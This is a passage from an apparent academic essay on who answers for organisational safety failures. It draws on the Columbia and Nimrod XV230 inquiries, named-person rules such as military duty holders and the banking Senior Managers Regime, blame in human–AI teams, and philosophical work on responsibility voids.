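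Even a large rise in reports would not show that flying had become safer. More reports can mean that people hide less or that more is going wrong, and comparing the counts before and after cannot show which. Reports prevent accidents only if someone reads them and has the power to act on them.

### How the Columbia investigators described individuals

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing 82 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) that the culture of NASA, the American space agency, had "as much to do with this accident as the foam".

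The Board traced that culture through a long series of decisions. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, but foam repeatedly broke off and hit shuttles that then returned safely. Engineers and managers gradually took each safe return as evidence that the strikes were harmless. Sociologist Diane Vaughan had called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged one of the boosters, and managers postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. The shuttle programme had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power over about a decade, and its managers were trying to meet a fixed date for delivering part of the International Space Station.

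While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing. Managers cancelled an early request and apologised to the department because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels. They then asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for images, without telling them how. In effect, the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before they could get the images that might have provided the evidence.

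NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board in briefings that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the Board (2003) found that this did not reflect reality. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up an office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the space centres still depended for funding on the programmes they were supposed to supervise. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam, but they only listened and agreed.

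NASA's experience is a serious problem for anyone who thinks it is enough to make safety everybody's job. On paper, its staff had a safety duty and the power to stop work, but they lacked the practical authority to use that power. The formal review before each launch had a related defect. All the responsible parties signed to confirm their agreement, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought "in effect renders no one accountable".

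The Board described individual conduct in some detail. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, repeatedly said that foam was a maintenance problem, not a danger to the flight. She was also due to manage the launch of the next mission, so a delay would have affected her own work. When she asked whether anyone had anything to add, the worried engineers said nothing because they lacked figures and felt intimidated by her position and the conclusions she had already reached. The Board criticised the arrangement that gave her two conflicting jobs, and said that managers should have asked participants for their views one by one, sought out dissent or brought in outsiders. It did not try to work out how much blame Ham deserved when it compared Columbia with Challenger.

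It did not excuse her or anyone else, either. The Board wrote that individuals "always must assume responsibility for their actions", but that resignations and transfers would not solve NASA's problems. Replacing people after an accident makes them look like the cause and falsely suggests that the problems have been fixed. The Board also wanted the White House and Congress to accept responsibility for the budgets and schedules they had imposed.

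The comparison with Challenger is the best evidence for this approach. Seventeen years separated the accidents, and NASA's leaders had changed, yet managers again overrode engineers' concerns about a fault that the agency had come to accept. Two unrelated groups of people are unlikely to have been careless in the same way by coincidence. But shuttles flew 87 missions between the accidents without a major incident, so the culture made a disaster more likely without making one inevitable on any particular flight. What individuals did on Columbia's last flight may therefore also have contributed to the accident.

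### What talk of culture can hide

The American sociologist Susan Silbey is suspicious of explanations of this kind. Kroll and colleagues report that she warned in 2009 that engineers often treat culture as a technology, like an operating system they can install. They agree with her, and describe culture as a "power-laden" set of norms and practices that people inherit. An investigator who blames "the culture" may imply that the staff had the wrong attitudes, when often those attitudes made sense given who could dismiss whom and what the company paid people to do. A ferry line might respond to an accident with a course on speaking up, but keep a bonus that gives captains a reason not to listen.

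The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 supports this objection. The bank's risk staff found in a test that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Employees had already found the danger, so training them to be more alert would have achieved little. Kroll and colleagues attribute the failure to the pursuit of short-term profit and a culture that rejected unwelcome information.

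A company cannot solve this just by appointing an official critic either. In experiments on group decisions, people assigned to argue against the majority had little effect when their colleagues knew they were playing a part. Kroll and colleagues think that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Permission to object is most useful when the organisation has agreed beforehand that certain objections will settle the matter, even when that means sacrificing other goals. Without that agreement, a junior pilot who overrules a captain has to win the argument about whether safety comes first during the flight.

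The natural reply to Silbey is that people can share duties towards a culture and still have very unequal ones. INSAG-4, a report by the IAEA's advisory group, treats power and incentives as part of safety culture. It holds that culture "flows down" from what senior management does, and makes the company's leadership responsible for its structure, resources and safety reviews. On this view, a board that rewards only punctuality has neglected its own duty to the culture, and sending the crew on a course does not fulfil that duty.

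The reply rebuts the claim that safety culture *must* hide power, but Silbey's warning still applies to how companies use the idea. Sending four hundred seamen on a course is much easier than persuading six directors to change how they pay themselves. Anyone judging a company's efforts should therefore begin with the duties that are most burdensome for its leaders.

Grading duties by rank also helps assign responsibility for the silence at Columbia's meeting more exactly. The engineers had a duty to say that they still wanted pictures of the wing, though fear and their lack of data partly excuse them. Ham had a larger duty, because she could have made it easy for them to speak and pursued the pictures herself. The people who cut the safety staff had a still larger duty towards the culture as a whole, even if they never heard about this piece of foam.

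The Columbia Accident Investigation Board assigned responsibility for culture to leaders in general: "Leaders create culture. It is their responsibility to change it." But six directors can all agree that the culture is their responsibility while each waits for another to raise the issue.

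## The case for naming one senior person

When six directors each wait for another to act, one remedy is to decide in advance which of them has to. A named-person rule is a law or policy that makes one identified senior person answer for a stated area, such as the safety of a fleet. The argument for such rules starts from the old complaint that a job given to everybody gets done by nobody.

This can happen without any of the directors being lazy. Each has a department to run, and raising a problem that falls between departments takes time and uses up goodwill. Any of the other five could raise it just as well. If nobody has mentioned the problem, each may also assume that a colleague has checked and found nothing wrong. The problem could still be there a year later even if all six sincerely accept their duty.

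Naming someone also changes whom it is fair to blame afterwards. Because nobody at the Herald's owners was in charge of safety as a whole, every director had some excuse for not looking at it. A director with that job would have had a duty to ask how captains knew the doors were shut, and the right to demand an answer. Worried captains would also have known whom to write to.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

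On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire, and it had no automatic extinguisher. About six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturers had introduced the design flaws that made this possible in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

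The best chance to find the danger came between 2001 and 2005, when three organisations worked on a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard that later destroyed XV230, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, then rated the fatal hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of them.

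Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who flew and maintained it had no part in writing the safety case. Very few of them even knew it existed, according to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to years of cuts and reorganisation. After a 1998 defence review, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years, while wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased demands on its aircraft. The Review's chapter on this period, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a shift from a safety culture to a "business culture". An inspection team had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed this as "uninformed,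 crew-room level, emotive comment".

Responsibility had also become hard to locate. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) joked that the ministry had more safety committees than the United Nations, and said it was "difficult to divine who was responsible or accountable for what".

Haddon-Cave blamed individuals as well as the culture. His report criticised three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the project team, two people at QinetiQ, and the two successive Chiefs of Defence Logistics who had presided over the cuts. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* holds that the pressures went some way to explaining the failures of the project team's leader, "whilst not excusing" them. Haddon-Cave found a dozen parallels with the loss of Columbia, but he was readier than that accident's investigators to say who deserved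 criticism. His position is consistent, because the project team could have read the reports before signing them off even though it could not have reversed the defence cuts.

The ministry had put the leader of the Nimrod project team in charge of the aircraft's safety case. Someone described his job to the inquiry as "awesome" in scope, and he said that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the tier of senior officers above him from the chain of formal responsibility for airworthiness. This suggests that whoever is named needs enough seniority to resist pressure for savings and enough time to do the job.

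### The duty holder system

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry clearly identify people, called duty holders, to answer for air safety at three levels. The government accepted this and most of the rest of his 84 recommendations. In response to the Review, it also set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which described the old arrangements as suffering from a "fundamental lack of ownership" of air safety. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* later confirmed that the duty holder structure was in place. By 2014 there were 35 duty holders for a military fleet of 1,876 aircraft (Military Aviation Authority, 2014).

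The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* sets out who the duty holders are. The head of each service is automatically a senior duty holder and appoints the others by name. Operating duty holders are two-star officers, the rank of a major-general, and delivery duty holders are usually station commanders. Each must have relevant experience and formally accept the post. They are personally and legally accountable for the risk to life from flying in their area, and must keep that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In the regulator's 2014 guidance, an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable.

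The post's powers match its responsibility. Duty holders should stop routine flying if they cannot show that the risks meet this standard. Each operating duty holder personally issues a safety statement for each type of aircraft, and flying stops if he or she withdraws it. Duty holders answer to the defence secretary for safety decisions through a separate chain, and their ordinary commanders may not try to influence them.

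The rule also covers cases where a duty holder is overruled. If a duty holder objects that a proposed saving will make flying unsafe, and the ministry overrules the objection in its annual budget, a named person of at least two-star rank or equivalent should be responsible for that decision. The duty holder still does not have to accept the risk. In war, an operational commander may order flying beyond the limits that a duty holder has set, but then has to justify the decision and accept the added risk. In both cases the responsibility passes to another identifiable person, whereas at NASA or on the Nimrod project a committee could set an objection aside without any one person having to answer for it.

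Under this system, three duty holders may answer for the same aircraft, so no one person is in charge of everything. All commanders also keep their ordinary duty of care. Haddon-Cave calls safety "everyone's personal responsibility", starting at the top. Leaving other people's duties in place partly answers the worry that they will stop caring about safety once someone is named as responsible.

### Named persons in other industries

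Other named-person rules differ in whom they select and in what that person can say in defence.

| Rule | Who answers | For what | With which powers | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable manager, in civil aviation | One manager per company, usually the chief executive | Meeting the safety rules and running an effective management system | Authority over the necessary money and activities | Depends on national law |
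| Duty holder, in British military aviation | Service chief, two-star officer, station commander | Risk to life from flying | Can stop routine flying | The risk was tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable |
| Senior manager, in British banking | Executives and certain directors whom regulators have approved | The area in a written statement of responsibilities | Those of the post | The manager took reasonable steps |
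| Responsible corporate officer, in US food and drug law | No one in advance, but any officer with authority over the violation | Breaches of the food and drug laws | Power to prevent or correct the breach | The officer was powerless to do so |

European Union law requires every airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the company can finance and carry out what the safety rules require. The manager needs control of the money. If the finance director can refuse to pay for an extra engineer whom the rules require, the airline has probably appointed the wrong person. British military aviation has a version of this post for contractors who fly military aircraft, and the Military Aviation Authority counted 17 such managers in 2014.

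The Senior Managers Regime began in British banks in 2016 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that top bankers avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped the idea.

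American food and drug law is stricter and does not depend on an appointment. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and wrote to him about both. When they returned to Baltimore in 1972, conditions had improved but there were still rodents. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

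The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to show that he knew he was doing wrong. Park could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Three justices dissented, partly because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for negligence.

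Their objection has moral force. An officer who took every reasonable step might still have had some power to prevent the violation, yet by the usual conditions for blame she would have done nothing wrong. Park is a weaker example of injustice, because after the first letter he had reason to doubt the people he relied on. The British banking test avoids this problem because it is based on the steps the manager took.

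### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

Named-person rules can also apply to technical posts. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' data from its former owner's computers to a new system. The data moved successfully, but the new system failed immediately. Many of the bank's 5.2 million customers could not use their accounts properly, and TSB did not return to normal until December. In 2022 two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

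In April 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been TSB's chief information officer, and under the Senior Managers Regime he was responsible for the bank's information technology, including the outsourcing of the new system to a sister company, which in turn depended on many subcontractors. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised this arrangement properly. Before the move, the sister company gave assurances that it was ready, and he did not question them enough. Some were only statements about what it expected its subcontractors to do.

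This resembles the Nimrod safety case, in which a customer accepted a supplier's word that the work was finished. In TSB's case, though, the regulator could point to a duty that one executive had held since before the failure. It did not have to prove that he wrote bad software or foresaw the breakdown.

The case also shows how someone in a technical post can be blamed for a failure when others may share the responsibility. TSB's board approved the move, and a review by the law firm Slaughter and May (2019) criticised the board for not asking harder questions about the timetable. The regulators did not fine the chief executive or any other director. That may have been correct, since failing to ask a good question is not always a breach of the rules. But a company could be tempted to name its chief engineer as the responsible person in order to protect its chief executive from blame.

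### When blame lands on the nearest person

The main objection to naming people is that the wrong person tends to be named. The term "moral crumple zone", which Porter and colleagues applied to the Uber safety driver, comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. Kroll and colleagues describe her analysis of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that counted as a failure under its certification, and no certificate covered how pilots and automation worked together, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

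The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is a clearer example. The car's software repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian with a bicycle, and each time it lost the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path and warned the safety driver too late. Uber had deactivated the car's automatic braking and did little to check that its drivers were paying attention, although people who watch a machine that usually works tend to stop watching closely.

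Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, count the driver's inattention as a cause, along with Uber's poor risk analysis, the deactivated braking, the weak monitoring and the lack of a safety culture. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family, so no court tested its liability for any of these failings. The driver, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

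Ryan and colleagues also drew a diagram of the duties at Uber before the crash. They named no individual as responsible for safety culture, "as it is a collective obligation", though they added that a person's degree of responsibility may depend on authority and seniority. But the driver had the well-defined task of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. Uber had thus given a precise duty to someone with no power over the car's design, while no particular person was responsible for safety culture. This will usually happen when a company names people only for the final task.

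Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found something similar in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the factory's 30 sensors wrongly reports that a full tank is empty, and flushing it ruins the milk. But only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Checking a tank by hand delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels, while flushing a full one costs 5,040 on average.

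The operator can guess correctly whether a tank is empty about 90 per cent of the time. Even when he suspects that an alert is false, there is a 99.775 per cent chance that it is true. The expected cost of checking is then about 748 shekels, against about 11 for pressing the button. He should therefore always press it, and because the alert then completely determines what he does, his responsibility is zero by the researchers' measure.

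Researchers asked five people at the factory to judge an operator in a story who had followed a false alert and spoiled a full tank. The control-room operator they asked thought the man in the story had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker held him fully or almost fully responsible. In another story, the operator suspected an alert, went to check and found it was true. Three of the five still held him responsible for the delay. The researchers call these answers anecdotal.

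The calculation is also less decisive than it looks, because it compares only pressing the button with climbing up to the tank. In the first story the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and, as he pointed out, a quick call to him might have saved the milk. But the questionnaire left out a manager with a maintenance budget, who could have done most. The sensors failed about once a month, so the manager could presumably have replaced them or added a second check.

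People may be especially ready to blame the human when the other member of a team is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The first member was a human employee, and the second was either another human or an AI system. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the first member.

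In the first experiment, participants imagined being that employee. They gave themselves 48 points on average when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a colleague. In the second, participants judged somebody else. When the harm was serious, that person received about 65 points alongside an AI and 51 alongside a human. The gap was similar for a filing error, at 65 against 54. In the other two experiments, the gaps were 9 to 10 points. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the gap in the second experiment.

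The pattern held across all four experiments, although the researchers had not preregistered them. Participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members, not the manager who set up the team or the company that supplied the AI, so the experiments cannot show that people would overlook those parties. They do suggest that when investigators consider only the people and machines closest to an error, the people will get more than an even share of the blame.

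### Blame by rank

Other research finds that people also look to those in authority when they assign responsibility. In *Everyday Justice* (1992), V. Lee Hamilton and Joseph Sanders described survey experiments in Detroit and the Japanese cities of Yokohama and Kanazawa. Residents heard short stories about wrongdoing that varied what the wrongdoer had done or intended and his role, such as whether he was in authority over the other person or an equal. Both affected how responsible people thought he was, but Americans gave more weight to his actions and intentions, while Japanese respondents gave more weight to his role.

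Leaders can be blamed for accidents they did nothing to cause. In *Blaming Leaders for Organizational Accidents*, Zemba, Young and Morris (2006) found that Japanese participants were readier than American participants to blame managers who had played no causal part in an organisation's accident. The researchers attribute this to the Japanese participants holding the organisation responsible and treating its leader as a proxy for it. Lewis rejected this kind of transfer of guilt.

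Blame after an accident can therefore fall on someone too junior or too senior, depending on who is judging and what they have been asked. Supporters of named-person rules can use this evidence to answer the objection. Without a rule, people still blame someone after an accident, but whom they blame depends in large part on chance and custom. A rule can set the rank of the person responsible before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet has a reason to protect a particular person, and can give whoever holds the post the powers the job needs. The Uber driver could brake, but she could not restore the automatic braking or stop the test programme, whereas a duty holder with the same worry could have stopped the cars.

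A rule can also protect leaders from blame for problems they inherited. The Military Aviation Authority requires a full review of an aircraft's safety case whenever responsibility for it passes to someone new. Under such a rule, the fourth director of the imaginary ferry line, who arrived two months before the sinking, would have learned what she was taking on and could have refused to let the ships sail until someone reported on the doors. If a careful review had still missed the problem, she would have had a good defence.

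The reply works only for rules with these features. A company that names a safety director without giving her a budget or the power to stop anything has merely found a more senior person to blame for accidents she could do little to prevent. Only evaluations can show whether even well-designed rules make people more careful. A simple test of fairness is to ask, before any accident, what the named person could do tomorrow if she thought the operation was unsafe.

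### Naming a person for a culture

Some rules make particular people responsible for culture. The Military Aviation Authority tells duty holders to "promote and lead by example an engaged Air Safety culture". British banking rules require larger banks to make one senior manager responsible for leading the board's development of the bank's culture, and another responsible for overseeing its adoption in daily business.

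Since nobody can guarantee other people's attitudes, a fair rule has to judge senior people by what they did to support the culture. Many of the necessary steps are specific enough to check. An operating duty holder must chair a meeting on risks across the whole area at least once a year, and another to examine whether each safety case is still valid. A bank's chief executive can show whether she changed a bonus that rewarded recklessness, or promoted someone who had brought her bad news. These duties meet the standard that Porter and colleagues set for roles, because they are clear and one person can carry them out.

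But completing a list of steps can become an end in itself. The Nimrod project had a safety management plan, an adviser and handover meetings, and still produced what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". If the named person only had to complete the list, she could do so perfectly while crews kept skipping checks. So she also needs a duty to find out whether the steps work, for instance by asking captains what happened the last time they delayed a departure, and to change those that don't.

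That further duty is the best reason to name someone for the culture as a whole, in addition to those named for its separate parts. Someone has to notice when every department has done its own job and the doors are still open. Seniority helps, because people watch what their leaders care about. "When a 3-Star is interested in safety, everyone is interested in safety," a junior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave's inquiry. If a director has done all this and a seaman still skips the check, the seaman is the one who must answer for it.

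## Can an organisation do harm for which no member is responsible?

The seaman may have an excuse too. If he and everyone above him have excuses, the result is a responsibility void, a harm that people's actions jointly produced but for which no individual is responsible.

Collectivists think a company can be responsible alongside its members, so their view does not depend on voids. But a void would give them their best answer to Hasnas, who holds that blaming a company adds nothing to blaming its managers. If the company is to blame and no manager is, "the company" cannot be shorthand for the managers. To show that a void exists, a collectivist has to show that every member lacked at least one of agency, causal influence, knowledge and a reasonable alternative, and that the company had all four. If the company also lacked one, the harm might be an accident, like List's stampede. An individualist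 has to find someone in each supposed void who met the conditions, or argue that the company did not meet them either.

### Voting against one's own judgment

Pettit proposes the discursive dilemma as a case of harm for which no member is responsible. In his example, three workers who own their firm vote on three separate questions and so approve a pay cut to buy a safety device, although all three oppose the cut. If their spouses complain, Pettit thinks the spouses can blame only the group, because no worker wanted the cut or was in a position to foresee that the procedure would produce it.

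Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have avoided helping the cut to pass by voting no on all three questions. Each instead voted yes twice, and so helped to cause it. All three are responsible if it was reasonable to expect them to vote no on questions they would privately answer yes; otherwise, none of them is. The void therefore depends on a moral rule against strategic voting, and Braham and van Hees call it a normative void.

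In 2009 they left open whether such voting was reasonable. They thought it less acceptable on questions of fact than in disputes about values, especially where members are chosen for their expertise. By 2018 they considered it a reasonable alternative. Their earlier caution suits safety better, because false votes are a bad habit in people who judge risks. But members could still object to the procedure itself under a rule against false votes, so the responsibility void remains only if they could not object or could not foresee the procedure's result.

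The reply also depends on this procedure, under which a no on any of the three questions can only make the cut less likely. Under some other rules, an answer can push the result either way, depending on the other answers. A member who does not know her colleagues' votes may then have no safer way to vote, even if she is willing to lie.

### Justified mistakes

Ignorance can also produce what Braham and van Hees call an epistemic void. Each person has a false but justified belief that leads them to give no weight to the possibility that occurs. Suppose a factory press closes only when two workers push their buttons at the same time. Their supervisor, who is usually reliable, has told each of them that the other has gone home. Each pushes their own button while cleaning it, and the press crushes a colleague's hand. Both workers helped to cause the injury, but neither had any reason to think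 that leaving the button alone would be safer.

An individualist will first ask whether the supervisor is responsible. A faulty clocking-out system may have misled her, in which case the individualist will ask whether whoever bought it is responsible. There is a responsibility void, meaning harm for which no member is responsible, only if everyone up the hierarchy has a valid excuse.

Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, reject this kind of excuse, arguing that other people have free will, so a belief about what they will do cannot justify taking a risk. On that view both workers are responsible, which seems harsh. The same conclusion is easier to accept for the captain of the Herald, though he was following the company's standing orders when he assumed that the doors were shut. Whether he has an excuse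 depends on whether a competent captain would have trusted the orders, and a theory of groups cannot settle that.

In *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation*, Duijf (2018) finds that voids arise only where people have justified false beliefs. He compares competitive settings, where people reason from their own interests, with cooperative ones, where each person asks what the group should do and then how to do their part.

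Duijf argues that competitive settings have no responsibility voids, meaning cases where a group is to blame but its members are not. If the members were right to compete, they were not acting as a group, so there is no group to blame. If they should have cooperated, the blame falls on those who did not. The first half of this argument is close to a matter of definition, because a case with no group to blame cannot count as a void, even if people suffered serious harm.

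Responsibility voids can arise in cooperative settings. In Duijf's example, two footballers attack together with no time to talk. They are equally likely to score on the left or the right, as long as the pass and the run go the same way. One passes left, the other runs right, and the team loses. Each can accuse the other of guessing wrongly, but neither guess was worse than the other. A void can also arise from a mistake about the outside world, if the person who made it had good reasons. Duijf suggests that expert panels may be more prone to voids than panels of laypeople, because experts' mistakes are more often justified.

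An agreement, or a convention that both players know, would have solved the footballers' problem. A company usually has more time to make one than they had. If two engineers on a night shift each leave an alarm to the other, the manager who could have written a rota is an obvious candidate for blame. Duijf concludes that some cases do require corporate responsibility, but somebody in a company could have prevented many of his cooperative voids by planning.

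### What it takes to rule out voids

A company could try to choose a decision procedure that never leaves a responsibility void. But according to a theorem that Braham and van Hees published in 2018, any procedure that never leaves a void and never fragments responsibility allows one person to dictate the outcome.

The theorem concerns the features of an outcome, such as "the product went on sale" and "the product was not delayed", which are two features of one release. Someone is responsible for a feature if she helped to cause it and had another option that was less likely to make her a cause of it. A procedure never leaves a void if, whatever people choose, each feature of the result has at least one person responsible for it.

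Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees imagine a hiring committee whose votes are tied between three candidates. Ben and Alice study voting theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. The member who voted for Alice is responsible only for the department hiring a voting theorist, and the member who voted for Charlie is responsible only for its hiring a man. Only the chair is responsible for both features.

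In the theorem, a dictator is someone who can bring about any possible outcome, whatever the others do. Someone who only has a veto is not a dictator, because they can block a release but cannot force one.

Braham and van Hees also give an abstract example with three players, which we can adapt to a release process. Three people decide what to do with an update that repairs a dangerous fault in a product already on sale. If anyone says "stop", the company cancels the update for good. If nobody says "stop" but someone says "delay", the company delays it. The company releases it only if all three say "release". Each person is certain the other two will say "release".

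Suppose all three do. The update goes out, so it is neither stopped nor delayed. Each person helped to cause all of this, since any of them could have changed the result. Each could have avoided contributing to the release by saying "stop" or "delay", to the failure to stop it by saying "stop", and to the failure to delay it by saying "delay". So all three are responsible for every feature of the outcome. If the update turns out to be faulty, none of them can claim to have had a smaller part in its release than the others.

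Now suppose one person says "stop", another says "delay" and the third says "release", though each still expected the others to say "release". The company cancels the update, and its customers are left with the dangerous fault.

| Feature of the outcome | Person who said "stop" | Person who said "delay" | Person who said "release" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update was stopped | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
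| The update was not released | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| The outcome was not a delay | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |

The person who said "delay" shares responsibility for the customers not getting the update, because her answer alone was enough to prevent a release. She is not responsible for the cancellation, which she did nothing to cause. The person who said "release" contributed to none of this.

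Braham and van Hees claim that responsibility fragments even if one person says "stop" and the other two say "release", because those two are responsible for the absence of a delay. Their definition of a cause does not support this, since a single "stop" determines the outcome and the other two answers cause nothing. Responsibility does fragment, however, if one person says "delay" and the other two say "release". The person who said "delay" is then responsible for every feature of the outcome, and the other two are responsible only for the fact that nobody stopped the update.

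The theorem implies only that some possible combination of choices, perhaps a very unlikely one, would leave a void or fragment responsibility. A shared decision can avoid both problems, as the unanimous release did. The theorem covers decisions with at least three possible outcomes, made by people who know the rules and have reasonable alternatives. It does not guarantee that a dictator would remove both problems. Because it deals only with individuals, a collectivist can accept it and hold the group responsible for whatever the members are not.

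### Shared power and vetoes

Braham and van Hees reject dictatorship because it concentrates power and loses the benefit of what other people know. They also reject voids, and mention the Herald as a case in which a void would let "culpable managers off the hook". This is a slip, since if managers are culpable, somebody is responsible and there is no void. But they have a good practical reason to avoid voids: if somebody always answers for serious harm, somebody always has a reason to stop it happening again. They therefore accept fragmentation, with some regret that it lets people argue about whose part mattered most.

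The same choice applies to safety culture. If a company wanted one person to answer for every feature of every outcome, and nobody else to answer for any, then by the theorem someone would need the power to dictate all those outcomes. No safety director can dictate whether a tired crew checks the doors. Where people share power, a company has to accept either gaps in responsibility or unequal responsibility, and unequal responsibility is usually better. Named-person rules already divide responsibility unequally. In British military aviation, a duty holder answers for letting an aircraft fly at an intolerable risk, while a mechanic answers for a repair he botched.

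Some researchers use a stricter test, holding people responsible only if they could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, apply it to clemency for prisoners on death row. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support him. Suppose the board refuses, and the prisoner is executed and later found to have been innocent. The board could not have made the governor agree, and the governor could not overrule the board, so neither is responsible by this test. The board is responsible by Braham and van Hees's test, because its refusal was enough to cause the death and its support would not have contributed to it.

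Braham and van Hees's test is the better guide to blame. Under the stricter one, two directors who each vetoed a warning light could both escape blame by pointing to the other's veto. But the stricter test is useful for designing procedures, because it shows where nobody has the power to put things right. Any senior manager who can stop a release alone could have prevented a bad one, but if all of them must agree before the company repairs a fault, none can guarantee the repair. A company that wants to be safe should therefore make it easy for one person to stop something dangerous, and avoid requiring everyone's consent to fix it.

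Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, apply the strict test to yes-or-no decisions in which everyone can see the earlier steps. They prove that such a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if, however events unfold, one person could at some point settle the matter either way. It need not always be the same person. In their example, a dean can make an unpopular decision himself or pass it to a committee of three, who vote by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, but the dean could have done so by deciding himself, so he is responsible for whatever the committee decides. A chief executive who hands the decision on a dangerous release to a committee is in the same position if she could have made it alone.

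### Harm that builds up without a vote

A safety culture usually gets worse without anyone deciding that it should. Braham and van Hees consider a similar case, the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each grazes too many cattle. No herder could have saved the pasture alone, but every herder is responsible if each one's grazing is part of some set of contributions just large enough to ruin it and each could have kept a few cows at home. This holds only if it was reasonable to expect them to hold back, so it does not cover a herder whose family would have starved as a result.

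*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* defends a similar view of strangers who fail to act together. Each person who did not do her part is responsible, anyone who tried to cooperate is not, and there is no separate collective to blame.

Harm can therefore build up without a vote and still be the responsibility of individual members. Captains who skip the check on the doors weaken a habit that protects the whole fleet, and each of them could have done the check. But Braham and van Hees assume that people know how their actions combine. Herders sharing a pasture can see the state of the grass, whereas a captain may reasonably think that his shortcut affects only his own ship.

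This excuse is weaker for someone who knows about a danger and puts off dealing with it. Heitzig and Hiller describe a person who hesitates to rescue a stranger and may not get a second chance. Even if he gets one and takes it, he has risked the stranger's life, and they think there is a case for holding him responsible to some degree. A director who postpones a repair every year takes the same kind of risk each time, even in years when nothing happens.

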